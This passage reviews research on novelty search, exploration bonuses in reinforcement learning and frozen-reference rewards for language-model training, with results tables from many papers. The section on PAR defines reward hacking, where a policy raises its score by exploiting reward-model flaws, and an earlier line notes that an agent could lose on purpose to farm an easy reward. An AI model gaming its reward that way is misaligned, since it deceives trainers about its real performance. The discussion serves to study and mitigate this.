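Lehman and Stanley expected the archive to limit backtracking. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue that this explanation is incomplete, because a large archive can succeed by making the search backtrack.

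One example is a spiral with 15 turns, where a candidate's behaviour is a point on the curve. Two biases push the search outward. A mutation changes the angle, and the same change of angle covers more distance on an outer turn. Novelty also depends on straight-line distance, so points on neighbouring turns count as close even if they are far apart along the curve. Without an archive, the population got stuck near the outer edge. It covered the whole spiral only when the experimenters removed both biases, which is rarely possible in a real problem.

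Novelty search with an unlimited archive solved the problem when both biases were present. The population first moved outward, and the archive filled with outer points until the inner turns were more novel. The population then moved back towards the centre, and these swings became smaller over time. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to cause a complete return, and consistent success required more than 1,000 entries.

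This is consistent with the good result with 250 entries in the maze, because a maze run succeeds as soon as one robot reaches the goal, while success on the spiral requires covering the entire curve. The spiral is also unusually hard, since there is only one path between any two points.

Returning to an area is therefore useful when it has been explored less than the rest, but wasteful when the archive has only lost its record of earlier visits. An individual candidate's novelty score looks the same in both cases.

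Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, tested what happens when the reference set stops changing. They ran novelty search normally, saved its archive and population as a frozen reference set, and restarted from a random population. They measured how much of the behaviour space the population's mutated offspring could reach, and how evenly. Both measures stayed low with the frozen set but recovered quickly in a control run that restarted the same way and kept updating its reference set. With a frozen set, the search can keep selecting the same apparently novel behaviours, because visiting them never lowers their scores.

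### Even coverage and its conditions

Since crowded areas score low and sparse areas score high, the search should eventually spread its effort evenly. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, propose a model in which the algorithm behaves in the long run like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This would be valuable because the algorithm can't sample behaviours directly. It can only change a candidate's genes (here, the weights of a network) and test what behaviour results. In their test, the model was consistent with a standard novelty search experiment.

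The result holds only in a bounded space, because an endless space always contains emptier areas farther out. It also describes the long run, and the spiral shows that an archive may have to be large before coverage evens out. Coverage is even only under the chosen description and distance, so a search that covers every final position in a maze evenly may still cover the possible routes very unevenly.

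In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand finds that the archives of simplified versions of novelty search converge to a set that covers the space while packing its members as efficiently as possible. This even spread applies to the archive as a whole, so a single generation can still be concentrated in one area.

Uniform sampling also helps explain the failure in the maze without outer walls. If 1% of all possible behaviours solve a task, uniform sampling needs about 100 candidates on average to find one. If the space becomes a hundred times larger but the set of solutions stays the same size, it needs about 10,000. One maze in Gomes and colleagues' study had no outer walls, and 99.5% of its reachable space was irrelevant to reaching the goal.

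### The behaviour description decides what is new

Two candidates with the same description are the same to novelty search, however differently they act. Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptions on the enclosed hard maze:

| Description | Result |
|---|---|
| Final position | 39 of 40 runs solved, average of 35,109 evaluations |
| 200 positions along the route | No significant loss of performance |
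| Cell of a 4 × 4 grid where the robot stops | Average of 117,107 evaluations |
| Final distance from the goal | 11 of 40 runs solved |

The grid distinguishes only 16 behaviours, yet the search still worked, at about a third of the original speed. Distance from the goal can take many more values but did much worse. It is the same for all points on a circle around the goal, so a robot on the right path can score low for novelty because another robot is stuck in a dead end at the same distance. The grid merges only positions that are close together, which usually offer similar ways forward.

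Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, state this more precisely. For each candidate, they consider how likely its descendants are to reach each level of performance after a given number of mutations. If two candidates have the same prospects, giving them the same description avoids redundant exploration. If their prospects differ, a shared description can hide the more promising one. Their experiments on an artificial problem and several mazes support this account. The account can't be used to design a description, though, because anyone who could calculate these prospects would already know the solution.

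The success with 200 positions is encouraging because that description has 400 dimensions. Lehman and Stanley attribute the success to NEAT, which tries simple networks first and so finds regular behaviours before chaotic ones. But Salehi and colleagues warn in *BR-NS* that distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, since for many distributions a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away. The 200-position result comes from one maze, so we can't tell from it how often this problem matters.

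A poor description of behaviour also makes novelty too easy to achieve. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of describing a maze robot by the direction it faces at the end. A robot that spins on the spot can then produce every possible behaviour without exploring the maze.

### Minimal criteria and other ways to add a goal

A simple remedy for aimless novelty is a *minimal criterion*, which, like a correctness gate, sets a candidate's novelty to zero unless it meets a basic requirement. In the open maze, for instance, a trainer could require the robot to finish inside the original walls.

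The requirement can bring deception back if it measures progress towards the goal. Gomes and colleagues based fitness on closeness to the goal and tested a *progressive* criterion that gave zero novelty to every candidate below the generation's median fitness. It did better than pure novelty search in the less deceptive mazes and worse in two highly deceptive ones, where the search has to go through candidates that the criterion rejects to reach the goal.

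Two ways of combining novelty and fitness had the highest success rates in the study, above that of pure novelty search. One was an equal-weight sum of the two scores. The other was *Pareto ranking*, which places one candidate above another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Pareto ranking also explored almost as evenly as pure novelty search. Giving novelty 75% of the weight in the sum brought little benefit over using novelty alone.

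In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) object that any such mixture reintroduces the misleading objective. In their method, a person picks promising behaviours from a small set and can request a short novelty search starting from them. This was three to four times faster than pure novelty search on the deceptive mazes. The objection is sound in principle, but the success of the mixtures shows that a partly misleading objective can still help when novelty keeps the search moving. Human selection also adds knowledge that the automatic methods lacked, since a person can see where a path leads.

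### Competing only with similar candidates

Minimal criteria and mixed scores still apply one standard of quality to all candidates, while *quality-diversity* methods compare performance only among candidates that behave alike. These methods are designed to return a collection of behaviours, with the best available example of each, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for a single best candidate.

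According to *Quality Diversity* (2016), the first quality diversity method was novelty search with local competition. A candidate's local score is the share of its k nearest neighbours in behaviour space that perform worse than it does, and Pareto ranking combines this score with novelty. Suppose the behaviour space describes the body shapes of simulated creatures, and k is 4. A one-legged hopper that moves at 1 metre per second and beats three of its four neighbours scores 0.75. A four-legged runner that moves at 3 metres per second but beats only one of its neighbours scores 0.25. Selection on speed alone would favour the runner, but local competition lets the hopper survive because it is fast for its body shape.

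The local score is a rank, so it has the weaknesses of ranks described earlier, and it falls as a candidate's neighbours improve.

*MAP-Elites* replaces these shifting neighbourhoods with a fixed grid. The experimenter divides the behaviour space into cells, and each cell stores the best candidate found there so far. The algorithm then repeats a short loop:

1. Choose a filled cell at random and mutate its candidate.
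2. Run the offspring and find the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Store the offspring if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.

The reference set for each comparison is a single stored candidate. The standard in a cell can only rise, and the algorithm never loses its record of a filled cell, so the cycling seen with limited archives can't occur. A good but fragile candidate also has time to produce useful offspring. Doncieux and colleagues suspect that pure novelty search does badly on some walking tasks because it replaces such candidates too quickly.

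The fixed grid also has drawbacks. Plain MAP-Elites doesn't favour rare behaviours when it chooses parents, so it can be slow to reach new areas. When Salehi and colleagues tried this sampling on the spiral, it failed to cover the curve in the allotted generations, because progress depended on choosing one particular cell. Coverage improved greatly when they kept novelty search's own population and also drew parents from the grid, favouring those whose recent offspring had landed in empty cells. Keeping only the best candidate in each cell can also stall progress if worse candidates are needed as steps towards a better one. *Quality Diversity* proposes a variant with a second slot per cell, which gives weaker candidates a 30% chance of being kept.

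The choice of behaviour description matters here too, and the interesting descriptions are often the least helpful for finding good solutions. Collecting creatures with different numbers of legs doesn't by itself produce better walkers. *Quality Diversity* calls a description *aligned* if finding new behaviours also tends to lead to better ones, as it does when a maze robot is described by its final position. Its unaligned example records which way the robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run. A robot could produce all 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations without reaching the goal.

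An earlier study by the same group found that unaligned descriptions often delay the discovery of passable solutions. The group addresses this by using two descriptions at once. In one version, novelty in final position helps the search get past dead ends, novelty in direction produces different styles of driving, and local competition compares a robot only with others that drive in a similar style.

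## Novelty bonuses that shrink as the agent learns

Novelty search uses novelty to choose which candidates to mutate. In reinforcement learning, a trainer can add a novelty term to the reward. At every step, the agent earns the task reward plus an *exploration bonus*, which is larger in a *state* (the agent's current situation, such as its position in a maze) it has rarely visited. Such bonuses help most when task rewards are rare. For example, in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that moves at random finds the key in the first room only once every few hundred thousand steps.

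The reference set here is the agent's own history, which grows with every step.

### Visit counts

A common count bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state, including the current visit. The agent receives 1 on its first visit, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. It therefore receives 18.6 in total for a hundred visits to one state, compared with 100 for visiting a hundred different states once each. A stricter version gives 1 for the first visit and nothing afterwards.

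Counts never fall, so the cycling that affects limited archives can't occur. But counting works only if states repeat. If every screen of a video game differs from the others by a few pixels, every screen has a count of 1 and earns the full bonus, even in familiar places. *Pseudo-counts* deal with this by estimating how often the agent has seen similar states.

### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaces the count with a neural network's prediction error. Its method, RND, uses the same pair of networks as BR-NS. The *target* has fixed random weights, and the *predictor* learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

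Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to check that the error falls as inputs become more familiar. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of a second digit. Its error on new images of the second digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target on every input, and the bonus would then vanish even in places the agent has never seen. The digit test suggests that this doesn't happen in ordinary training. But *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the gradual loss of the signal as a serious drawback of RND, along with its sensitivity to how the random network is initialised.

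On six Atari games with rare rewards, the average scores were:

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Gravitar | Solaris | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 3,426 | 3,387 | 0 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | 3,906 | 3,282 | −3 |
| PPO with a bonus for mispredicting the next screen | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 3,371 | 3,246 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 3,351 | 12,327 | 6,464 |

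RND made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. Even agents trained only on the bonus, without the game's score, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

The bonus is less useful for long-term plans. To finish that level, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, which means leaving easier doors closed. Opening an easy door brings an immediate reward, and the agents rarely learned to wait. Once they had collected every reward they could reliably get, they also kept jumping over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in an agent's experience.

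### Random sources that stay novel

As the third row of the table shows, randomness can keep a novelty bonus from shrinking if the bonus is the error in predicting what happens next. With heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. An agent with this bonus could watch coin flips or television static forever, which is known as the *noisy TV* problem.

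This happened in the Atari tests because the games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Near a doorway, the predictor couldn't tell whether the agent's next step would take it into the next room. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent went back and forth between two rooms.

RND avoids this because its predictor never has to predict the future. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor can learn the correct output for a screen that shows heads and for one that shows tails. Static is harder to learn because each frame is a new image.

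Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, tested this kind of noise with a maze in which every piece of wall changes colour at random at every step, so the agent is unlikely to see the same screen twice. Their bonus compares embeddings from a network trained to look at two consecutive screens and identify the action the agent took between them. Wall colours don't help with this task, so the embeddings mostly represent things the agent can influence. The risk is that the bonus will also ignore important events that the agent doesn't control.

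### Why a shrinking bonus is hard to learn from

Many agents store *value estimates*, which predict the total future reward from a state or action. Agents build these estimates from past rewards, so the estimates lag behind a falling bonus. Suppose the nth visit to a room gives a bonus of 1/√n, and after each visit the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the bonus it just received. If the estimate is 1 after the first visit, it is still 0.64 after the tenth, although the eleventh visit will give only 0.30. A second room with four earlier visits would give 0.45, but the agent would go back to the first room even if its estimate for the second were correct.

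*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that bonuses for reaching new areas persist in the estimates in this way. It adds that learning from a moving target takes more data, which is particularly wasteful when the task reward is fixed.

The best policy also changes as the bonuses shrink. After many visits to the left side of a maze, the right side gives a larger bonus, and later the left side does again. An agent that observes only its position can't tell these situations apart, so no fixed rule for choosing a direction can be right in both. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) compare this to a task with different rewards at odd and even steps, where the agent can't see the step number.

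The bonus may also disappear before the policy has learned to follow it. New states lead to other new states, so the policy needs to learn to reach them while they still give a bonus. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel, they kept the predictor's batch size the same, so that the bonus would fall at the same rate while the policy learned from more data. The average score on Montezuma's Revenge reached 10,070 with 1,024 copies, compared with 7,570 with 32 copies and a longer run.

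They also tried separate value estimates for the bonus and the game score, expecting this to help because only the bonus changes over time. It didn't help when both estimates stopped at the end of a game. But separate estimates let the bonus continue past a game over, so the agent loses less by trying a risky route to a new room, and agents trained this way explored more rooms. The score should still stop at a game over, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

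### Episodic and lifelong memory

RND compares each screen with everything the agent has seen since training began. Once a corridor is familiar, it earns the agent no bonus, even if it leads to a part of the game the agent has not explored. Badia and colleagues therefore built an agent called Never Give Up (NGU), which combines RND with a second memory that starts empty in every *episode*, or play of the game.

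The episodic memory stores an embedding of each state in the current episode. NGU estimates a visit count, n, by adding up the similarities between the current embedding and its nearest neighbours in the memory. An exact copy adds 1, while a state at the typical neighbour distance adds about 0.001, so only near-copies add much to the count. The episodic bonus is approximately 1/√n. A state that the agent has visited in thousands of earlier episodes gets the same episodic bonus as a new one, as long as neither resembles anything from the current episode.

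A lifelong factor then multiplies the episodic bonus:

α = 1 + (RND error − average error) / standard deviation of the error

NGU limits the lifelong factor to between 1 and 5, so it can increase the bonus for unfamiliar states but can't remove it for familiar ones. For example, if the memory holds four copies of a state, the episodic bonus is 0.5. The bonus stays at 0.5 if the state's RND error is average or lower, and rises to 1.5 if the error is two standard deviations above average.

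This bonus never disappears, so a policy trained on it would keep exploring instead of concentrating on the game. NGU handles this by training one network to play with many weights on the bonus, including zero. The zero-weight policy is trained only to raise the score, but it still uses what the network learned from exploring.

NGU doubled its base agent's performance on the hard-exploration Atari games. It averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where no earlier method had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-designed features. RND scored −3 on the same game, but NGU also uses a different learning algorithm and more elaborate training, so the difference doesn't show the effect of episodic memory alone. Agent57, which builds on NGU, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021).

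### Giving the agent the bonus's own statistics

NGU also gives the agent its most recent bonus as an input, which makes the reward more predictable. Creus Castanyer and colleagues go further with Stationary Objectives for Exploration (SOFE), which gives the agent all the changing numbers that determine the bonus. For a count bonus, this is the full table of visit counts. The reward still changes as the counts change, but it is a fixed function of what the agent observes. The agent can therefore learn a rule such as "go to the nearest area with low counts", which stays correct throughout training.

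The same idea works for bonuses that don't use explicit counts. One of them, E3B, embeds each state as a vector ψ and pays

bonus = ψᵀ C⁻¹ ψ

where C is the sum of ψψᵀ over the states visited in the episode. If every state has its own coordinate, C is a diagonal table of counts and the bonus is 1/n. SOFE gives the agent the matrix C.

The cost is a much larger set of possible inputs, since the same position now comes with many different tables. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expected neural networks to cope with this better than with a moving reward, and most of their tests support that:

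- In mazes without a goal and in a large 3D world, agents generally covered more of the map with SOFE than with the same count bonus alone.
- In a maze whose only reward required 75 coordinated actions, three learning algorithms came close to the best possible score, but only with SOFE. One had a recurrent memory and could in principle have learned to count for itself.
- In Procgen-Maze, which generates a new maze with new graphics in each episode, E3B reached the goal consistently only with SOFE.

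The results were less clear on DeepSea, a grid where the agent must move right at every step to reach the only large reward. SOFE was compared with DeRL, which trains separate policies for exploring and for solving the task. With the learning algorithm DQN, SOFE scored 0.70, 0.65 and 0.42 on the three largest grids, and DeRL scored 0.40, 0.53 and 0.10. But with A2C, DeRL did better on four of the five grids, and with PPO each method did better on some. The claim that SOFE is better on the harder grids therefore depends on the DQN results.

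In another test, the experimenters gave trained agents a false table that marked every position but one as visited. The agents went directly to the remaining position. This confirms that they use the counts, but it also suggests another explanation for the gains. The table shows agents where they have been, which would make exploration easier even if an unstable reward were not a problem.

### ExTra: a memory for each prompt

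Language models can also compare new outputs with old ones. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, store embeddings of the six most recent correct solutions to each maths problem. A new correct solution earns

bonus = 1 − highest cosine similarity to a stored solution or a correct sibling

and a wrong one earns nothing. If the closest match has a similarity of 0.9, the bonus is 0.1.

The trainer adds the bonus to the GRPO advantage after dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all six solutions in a group are correct, five with a bonus of 0.10 and one with 0.12. If the trainer added the bonuses before normalising, this tiny difference would produce advantages of −0.45 for the five and +2.24 for the sixth. Because it adds them afterwards, the advantages are 0.10 and 0.12, so every correct solution becomes more likely. By contrast, DARLING can make correct but common solutions less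 likely in such a group.

Hu and colleagues support this choice with analysis but no experiment. The best placement may depend on the bonus's purpose, since Hwang and Hwang found that their bonus for rare answers prevented collapse only when added before the division.

A correctness gate means that novelty can't help with a problem the policy never solves. For those problems, ExTra has a separate mechanism. It picks a promising partial solution, judged by how confident the model's token choices were, and has the model continue from there. Average results on six maths benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B were:

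| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Partial solutions only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Both, bonus × 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Both, bonus × 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Both, bonus × 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |
| Both, novelty measured by word sequences | 51.0% | 68.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the bonus, but at five times its standard weight the model did worse than with GRPO. Embeddings were clearly better than word sequences for pass@16, although they added about 200 seconds to each training step. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the gains were only 1.0 point in pass@1 and 2.6 points in pass@16.

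None of these tests removes the memory while keeping the comparison with siblings, so we can't tell whether remembering old solutions helps. The memory is also very short. When all six solutions in a group are correct, they replace everything in it, so a method the policy skipped that time can look new the next time.

### Venture: calibrating a bonus for robots

*Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) rewards novelty before the first success. The policy is a robot controller that receives camera images and a written instruction, and it earns a task reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A correctness gate would block every bonus on a task the policy never solves.

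Venture (unrelated to the Atari game) computes an RND error from the policy's internal representation of the scene. It subtracts a running average of recent errors, divides by their running standard deviation and sets negative results to zero. As the whole environment becomes familiar, the average falls too, so a state still gets a bonus as long as it is more novel than the recent average. The total bonus can therefore persist even as the bonus for each state fades.

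A fixed weight, chosen at the start of training, sets the average novelty reward per episode to a tenth of the reward for one success. To check whether the average would stay there, Yardımcı replayed 900 stored episodes while updating the predictor and the running statistics. When the initial statistics came from the first batch of data, the average fell to 0.04–0.05 times the success reward over the next four rounds, then settled at 0.08–0.09. When the statistics started at an arbitrary mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, the average rose to 2.3–2.9 times the success reward. At that level, a failed episode that found unusual states could have earned more than two successful ones.

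The likely cause is that the weight was set while the scale was wrong. If raw errors are around 0.02, they initially count as 0.02 standard deviations, and the trainer needs a large weight to reach the target. Once the running statistics match the real errors, the average positive deviation might be around 0.4, and the same weight produces a bonus twenty times as large.

Calibration kept the bonus small, but the bonus did not produce new skills. The starting policy had no successes on 65 of 90 simulated tasks. On those 65 tasks, training with the bonus produced 3 successes in 1,156 episodes, and training without it produced 5 in 1,106. The signal recognised most unfamiliar tasks, so a failure to recognise them does not explain this result. In a separate test, it scored an episode of an unsolved task higher than an episode of a solved one 82% to 84% of the time.

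On ten tasks left out of training, the starting policy succeeded in 74 of 100 episodes. The final policy trained with the bonus succeeded in 75, and the one trained without it succeeded in 66. This difference could be due to chance, and each condition had only one training run.

### ANCHOR: a fixed database and a growing record

Hovmand, Elsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR*, search for new crystals. A policy trained with GRPO chooses the chemical elements and their proportions, and a frozen model predicts the atoms' arrangement. The reward combines stability, novelty, diversity within the group, and a 1/√n bonus for rarely tried formulas.

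The novelty score compares the distances between atoms in a new crystal with those in known crystals of the same formula. ANCHOR calculates one score against a fixed database of about 45,000 structures and another against its record of earlier discoveries, then uses the lower score. If neither the database nor the record contains the formula, the score is 0.75.

Hovmand and colleagues removed parts of the method and drew three samples of 1,000 crystals from each trained policy. The last two columns count only crystals that are also distinct and absent from the database. "Metastable" means close to stable. The element limits restrict each group to a random subset of elements.

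| Version | Distinct formulas | Metastable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.9% | 47.6% | 22.1% |
| Database only, no record | 99.8% | 39.7% | 14.7% |
| Yes-or-no novelty | 100.0% | 25.0% | 8.9% |
| No count bonus | 100.0% | 32.8% | 12.6% |
| Record, but no count bonus or element limits | 100.0% | 52.0% | 16.3% |
| No record, count bonus or element limits | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the record. Without it, the policy produced about seven formulas over and over, because a comparison with a fixed database gives every repeat the same reward. The count bonus can also prevent this collapse by itself, so removing only the record does much less harm. Yes-or-no novelty did badly because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Once the policy had moved beyond the formulas in the database, every crystal counted as novel, and the subtraction cancelled the reward.

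During a full training run, matches with formulas in the policy's own record fell from 1,078 in the first fifth to 635 in the last, even though the record kept growing, so the policy moved away from what it had already found. It is less certain that the crystals are stable, because the evaluation used the same family of simulators as the training reward. Under another benchmark's validity rules, the share of stable new crystals was 13.6% with the original simulators and 0.4% with the benchmark's own simulators.

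ANCHOR also confines the changing reward to one part of the system. Finding a crystal makes it less useful to find again but doesn't make its structure less plausible, so Hovmand and colleagues train only the policy that chooses formulas. When they also trained the structure model on the full reward, the share of stable new crystals fell from 22.1% to 6.3%. Training the structure model on stability alone, which doesn't depend on the search's history, still reduced the share to 10.7%. Most of the drop therefore came from training that model on rewards at all, and a smaller part came from the changing novelty score.

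## Scoring against a fixed set of outputs

A *frozen reference* is a reference set or model that stays the same throughout training. A common way to build one is to sample a few responses to each prompt from the starting model, score them and store the scores. An output then gets the same reward whenever the policy produces it. For example, if the stored scores average 6 and the reward is the difference from that average, a response that scores 6 always gets 0, however well the policy's other responses to the prompt score.

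Because the reference outputs don't change, the average reward rises as the policy improves, so a trainer can use it to track progress. But once the policy is well ahead of the starting model, it learns very little from beating that model's outputs.

### Win rates and quantiles

Suppose a trainer has stored K responses to a prompt from the starting model. A new response y can earn the share of them that it beats:

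C(y) = (number that score lower than y + half the number that tie) / K

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls this the calibrated reward. C estimates the chance that a single response beats a random response from the starting model. The average of C over the policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the starting model, so a policy that maximises average C also maximises that win rate.

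Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use nearly the same number, the *quantile* of y's score among the stored scores:

Q(y) = share of stored responses that score no higher than y

The two formulas differ only in how they count ties. Like a rank among siblings, a quantile depends on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. It also puts all prompts on one scale. A fresh response from the starting model is equally likely to land at any quantile, whether the reward model scores that prompt's responses around 2 or around 200.

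Balashankar and colleagues store 100 responses per prompt. They prove that this puts every estimate of C within about 0.14 of its true value, with 95% probability. Halving that margin would take 400 responses. In their experiments, the method roughly matched GRPO's trade-off between win rate and drift from the starting model, without sampling a new group for every comparison.

The common scale also lets a trainer adapt the reward to how people will use the model. If users will draw four responses and keep the best, the top quantiles matter most, and a reward of e^(10C) gives those quantiles most of the weight. Rewards of this kind raised the best-of-N win rate by up to 3% over the best alternative on a helpfulness task and by up to 8% on summaries.

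A judge that only compares pairs can work with stored responses too. Wang and colleagues have a second version of RRC that counts wins over fixed "anchor" responses instead of wins over siblings. For a group of 64, comparing all pairs takes 2,016 comparisons, while eight anchors need only 512. With eight votes per comparison, the two versions scored as follows on three chat benchmarks:

| Judge | Opponents | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench |
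|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Siblings | 37.8 | 9.8 | 56.7 |
| 3B | Fixed anchors | 37.5 | 10.2 | 58.2 |
| 8B | Siblings | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 |
| 8B | Fixed anchors | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

Anchors did better in five of the six comparisons, though mostly by a point or two. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the stability of the fixed standard. Eight or sixteen anchors gave most of the gain, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly.

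### Subtracting a stored score

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, keep the size of the gaps. Their contrastive reward is

r(y) − average score of the stored responses to the same prompt

The experiments compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained using PPO with contrastive rewards to one trained using ordinary PPO. On prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 judged which response was better, and people decided the unclear cases. The contrastive model's response was preferred 32% of the time and the ordinary PPO model's 15%, and the rest were ties. On a separate safety dataset, the figures were 37% and 31%.

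Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction penalises responses the reward model is unsure about and encourages improvement over the starting model. This seems too strong, because the stored average is a constant baseline for any one prompt. Subtracting it can reduce noise but can't change which policy is best. Under GRPO it would have no effect, because subtracting the group's mean cancels it.

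The effect of storing more responses fits this reading. On helpfulness prompts, the margin over PPO rose from 2.9 points with one stored response to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five, as expected if a single response makes a noisy baseline. Part of the gain may also come from a rescaling step, which multiplies the contrastive reward by the ratio of the raw reward's running average to its own. If the raw rewards average 8 and the contrastive ones 2, differences between responses count four times as much relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

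### When every output beats the reference

Suppose the stored scores for a prompt are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 0. As the policy improves, its typical response might go from a score of 6 to a score of 14:

| Score of the new response | Quantile | Score minus stored mean | Average sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 0.985 |
| 14 | 1 | 8 | 0.998 |

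A response that scores 6 beats the 0 and ties with the 6, so its quantile is 2/5. Above 9, the quantile stays at 1. If a group scores 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10, all five responses earn 1, and GRPO gets no signal from them. Storing more responses delays this, but the starting model matches the best of 100 samples about once in a hundred tries, and a policy can come to beat it routinely. With a single stored response, the signal fades sooner, because once the policy beats that response nearly every time, most groups contain only wins.

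The last column comes from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). *Reward hacking* is when a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model without giving better answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues argue that very high scores are the least trustworthy, so the reward should flatten there, leaving little to gain from pushing a score higher. Their reward, PAR, averages σ(r − r_ref) over the stored responses, where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Under the usual model of preferences, each term is the probability that people would prefer the new response to that stored one.

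Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and measured its win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rate collapsed to 0.1% with the raw reward but reached 70.8% with PAR, which needed only one stored response per prompt. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum, which needs no stored responses, reached 67.0%, so most of PAR's protection doesn't depend on a frozen reference. *Echo-N1* (2025) also reports less reward hacking when a reward model gives the probability of beating a fixed, high-quality answer instead of a raw score, but this change, like PAR, both adds a reference and caps the reward.

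PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because large rewards mainly disrupt PPO's critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably also contributes, since it undoes much of PAR's flattening of rewards. Responses that score 12 and 14 get almost the same reward under PAR, but in a group of two their advantages would be −1 and +1.

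### Training towards a known target

Freezing the reference has a mathematical benefit that Matrenok and colleagues exploit in their method, QRPO. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's drift, where drift is the policy's average of log(π/π₀) and π₀ is the starting model. The best policy is then

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(R/β) over the starting model's responses. If a trainer knew Z, each response would have a known target probability, and training could simply fit those targets. But rare, high-scoring responses dominate the average. For normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

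Quantiles remove the problem. Since the starting model's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is an integral with a simple answer:

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(q/β) dq = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

For β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. A response at the median should become 0.07 times as likely as it was, one at quantile 0.77 should stay equally likely, one at quantile 0.9 should become 3.7 times as likely, and one at the top should become ten times as likely. The policy can learn these targets from one stored response at a time, with no need to pair or group it with other responses.

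With the same numbers, a frozen reference limits learning. No response can become more than about ten times as likely, however good it is, and a perfectly trained policy would stop improving once it beat the starting model 90% of the time. Lowering β raises the limit but increases drift.

On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6% on one dataset and 49.8% on another. The best of three alternatives had 49.2% and 47.0%. With a Mistral model, QRPO was 0.4 points ahead on the first dataset and tied on the second. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO passed 32.7% of test cases, compared with 30.2% for the best alternative.

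QRPO needed few stored responses. The best models on the first dataset used one per prompt, so every quantile was either 0 or 1. More stored responses helped when the training responses came from the starting model, but hardly mattered when they came from a stronger model. The stronger model's responses scored higher than almost anything the starting model produced, so extra samples from the starting model rarely scored close enough to tell those responses apart.

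### Novelty under a frozen model

A frozen model can also measure how unusual an output is. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) used one to study whether training a model on puzzles improves its performance at mathematics. They first trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions to four kinds of logic puzzle. They then applied reinforcement learning with GSPO on the same kinds of puzzle. Neither stage included maths problems.

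The novelty bonus works as follows:

1. Run each solution through the frozen model from the end of the imitation stage, and record how improbable that model finds each token (the negative log of its probability).
2. Average the 100 largest values. This is the solution's novelty score.
3. Among the correct solutions to the same puzzle, convert the scores to z-scores and clip them to between −2 and 2.
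4. Add 0.1 times the result to the reward of each correct solution. Wrong solutions get no bonus.

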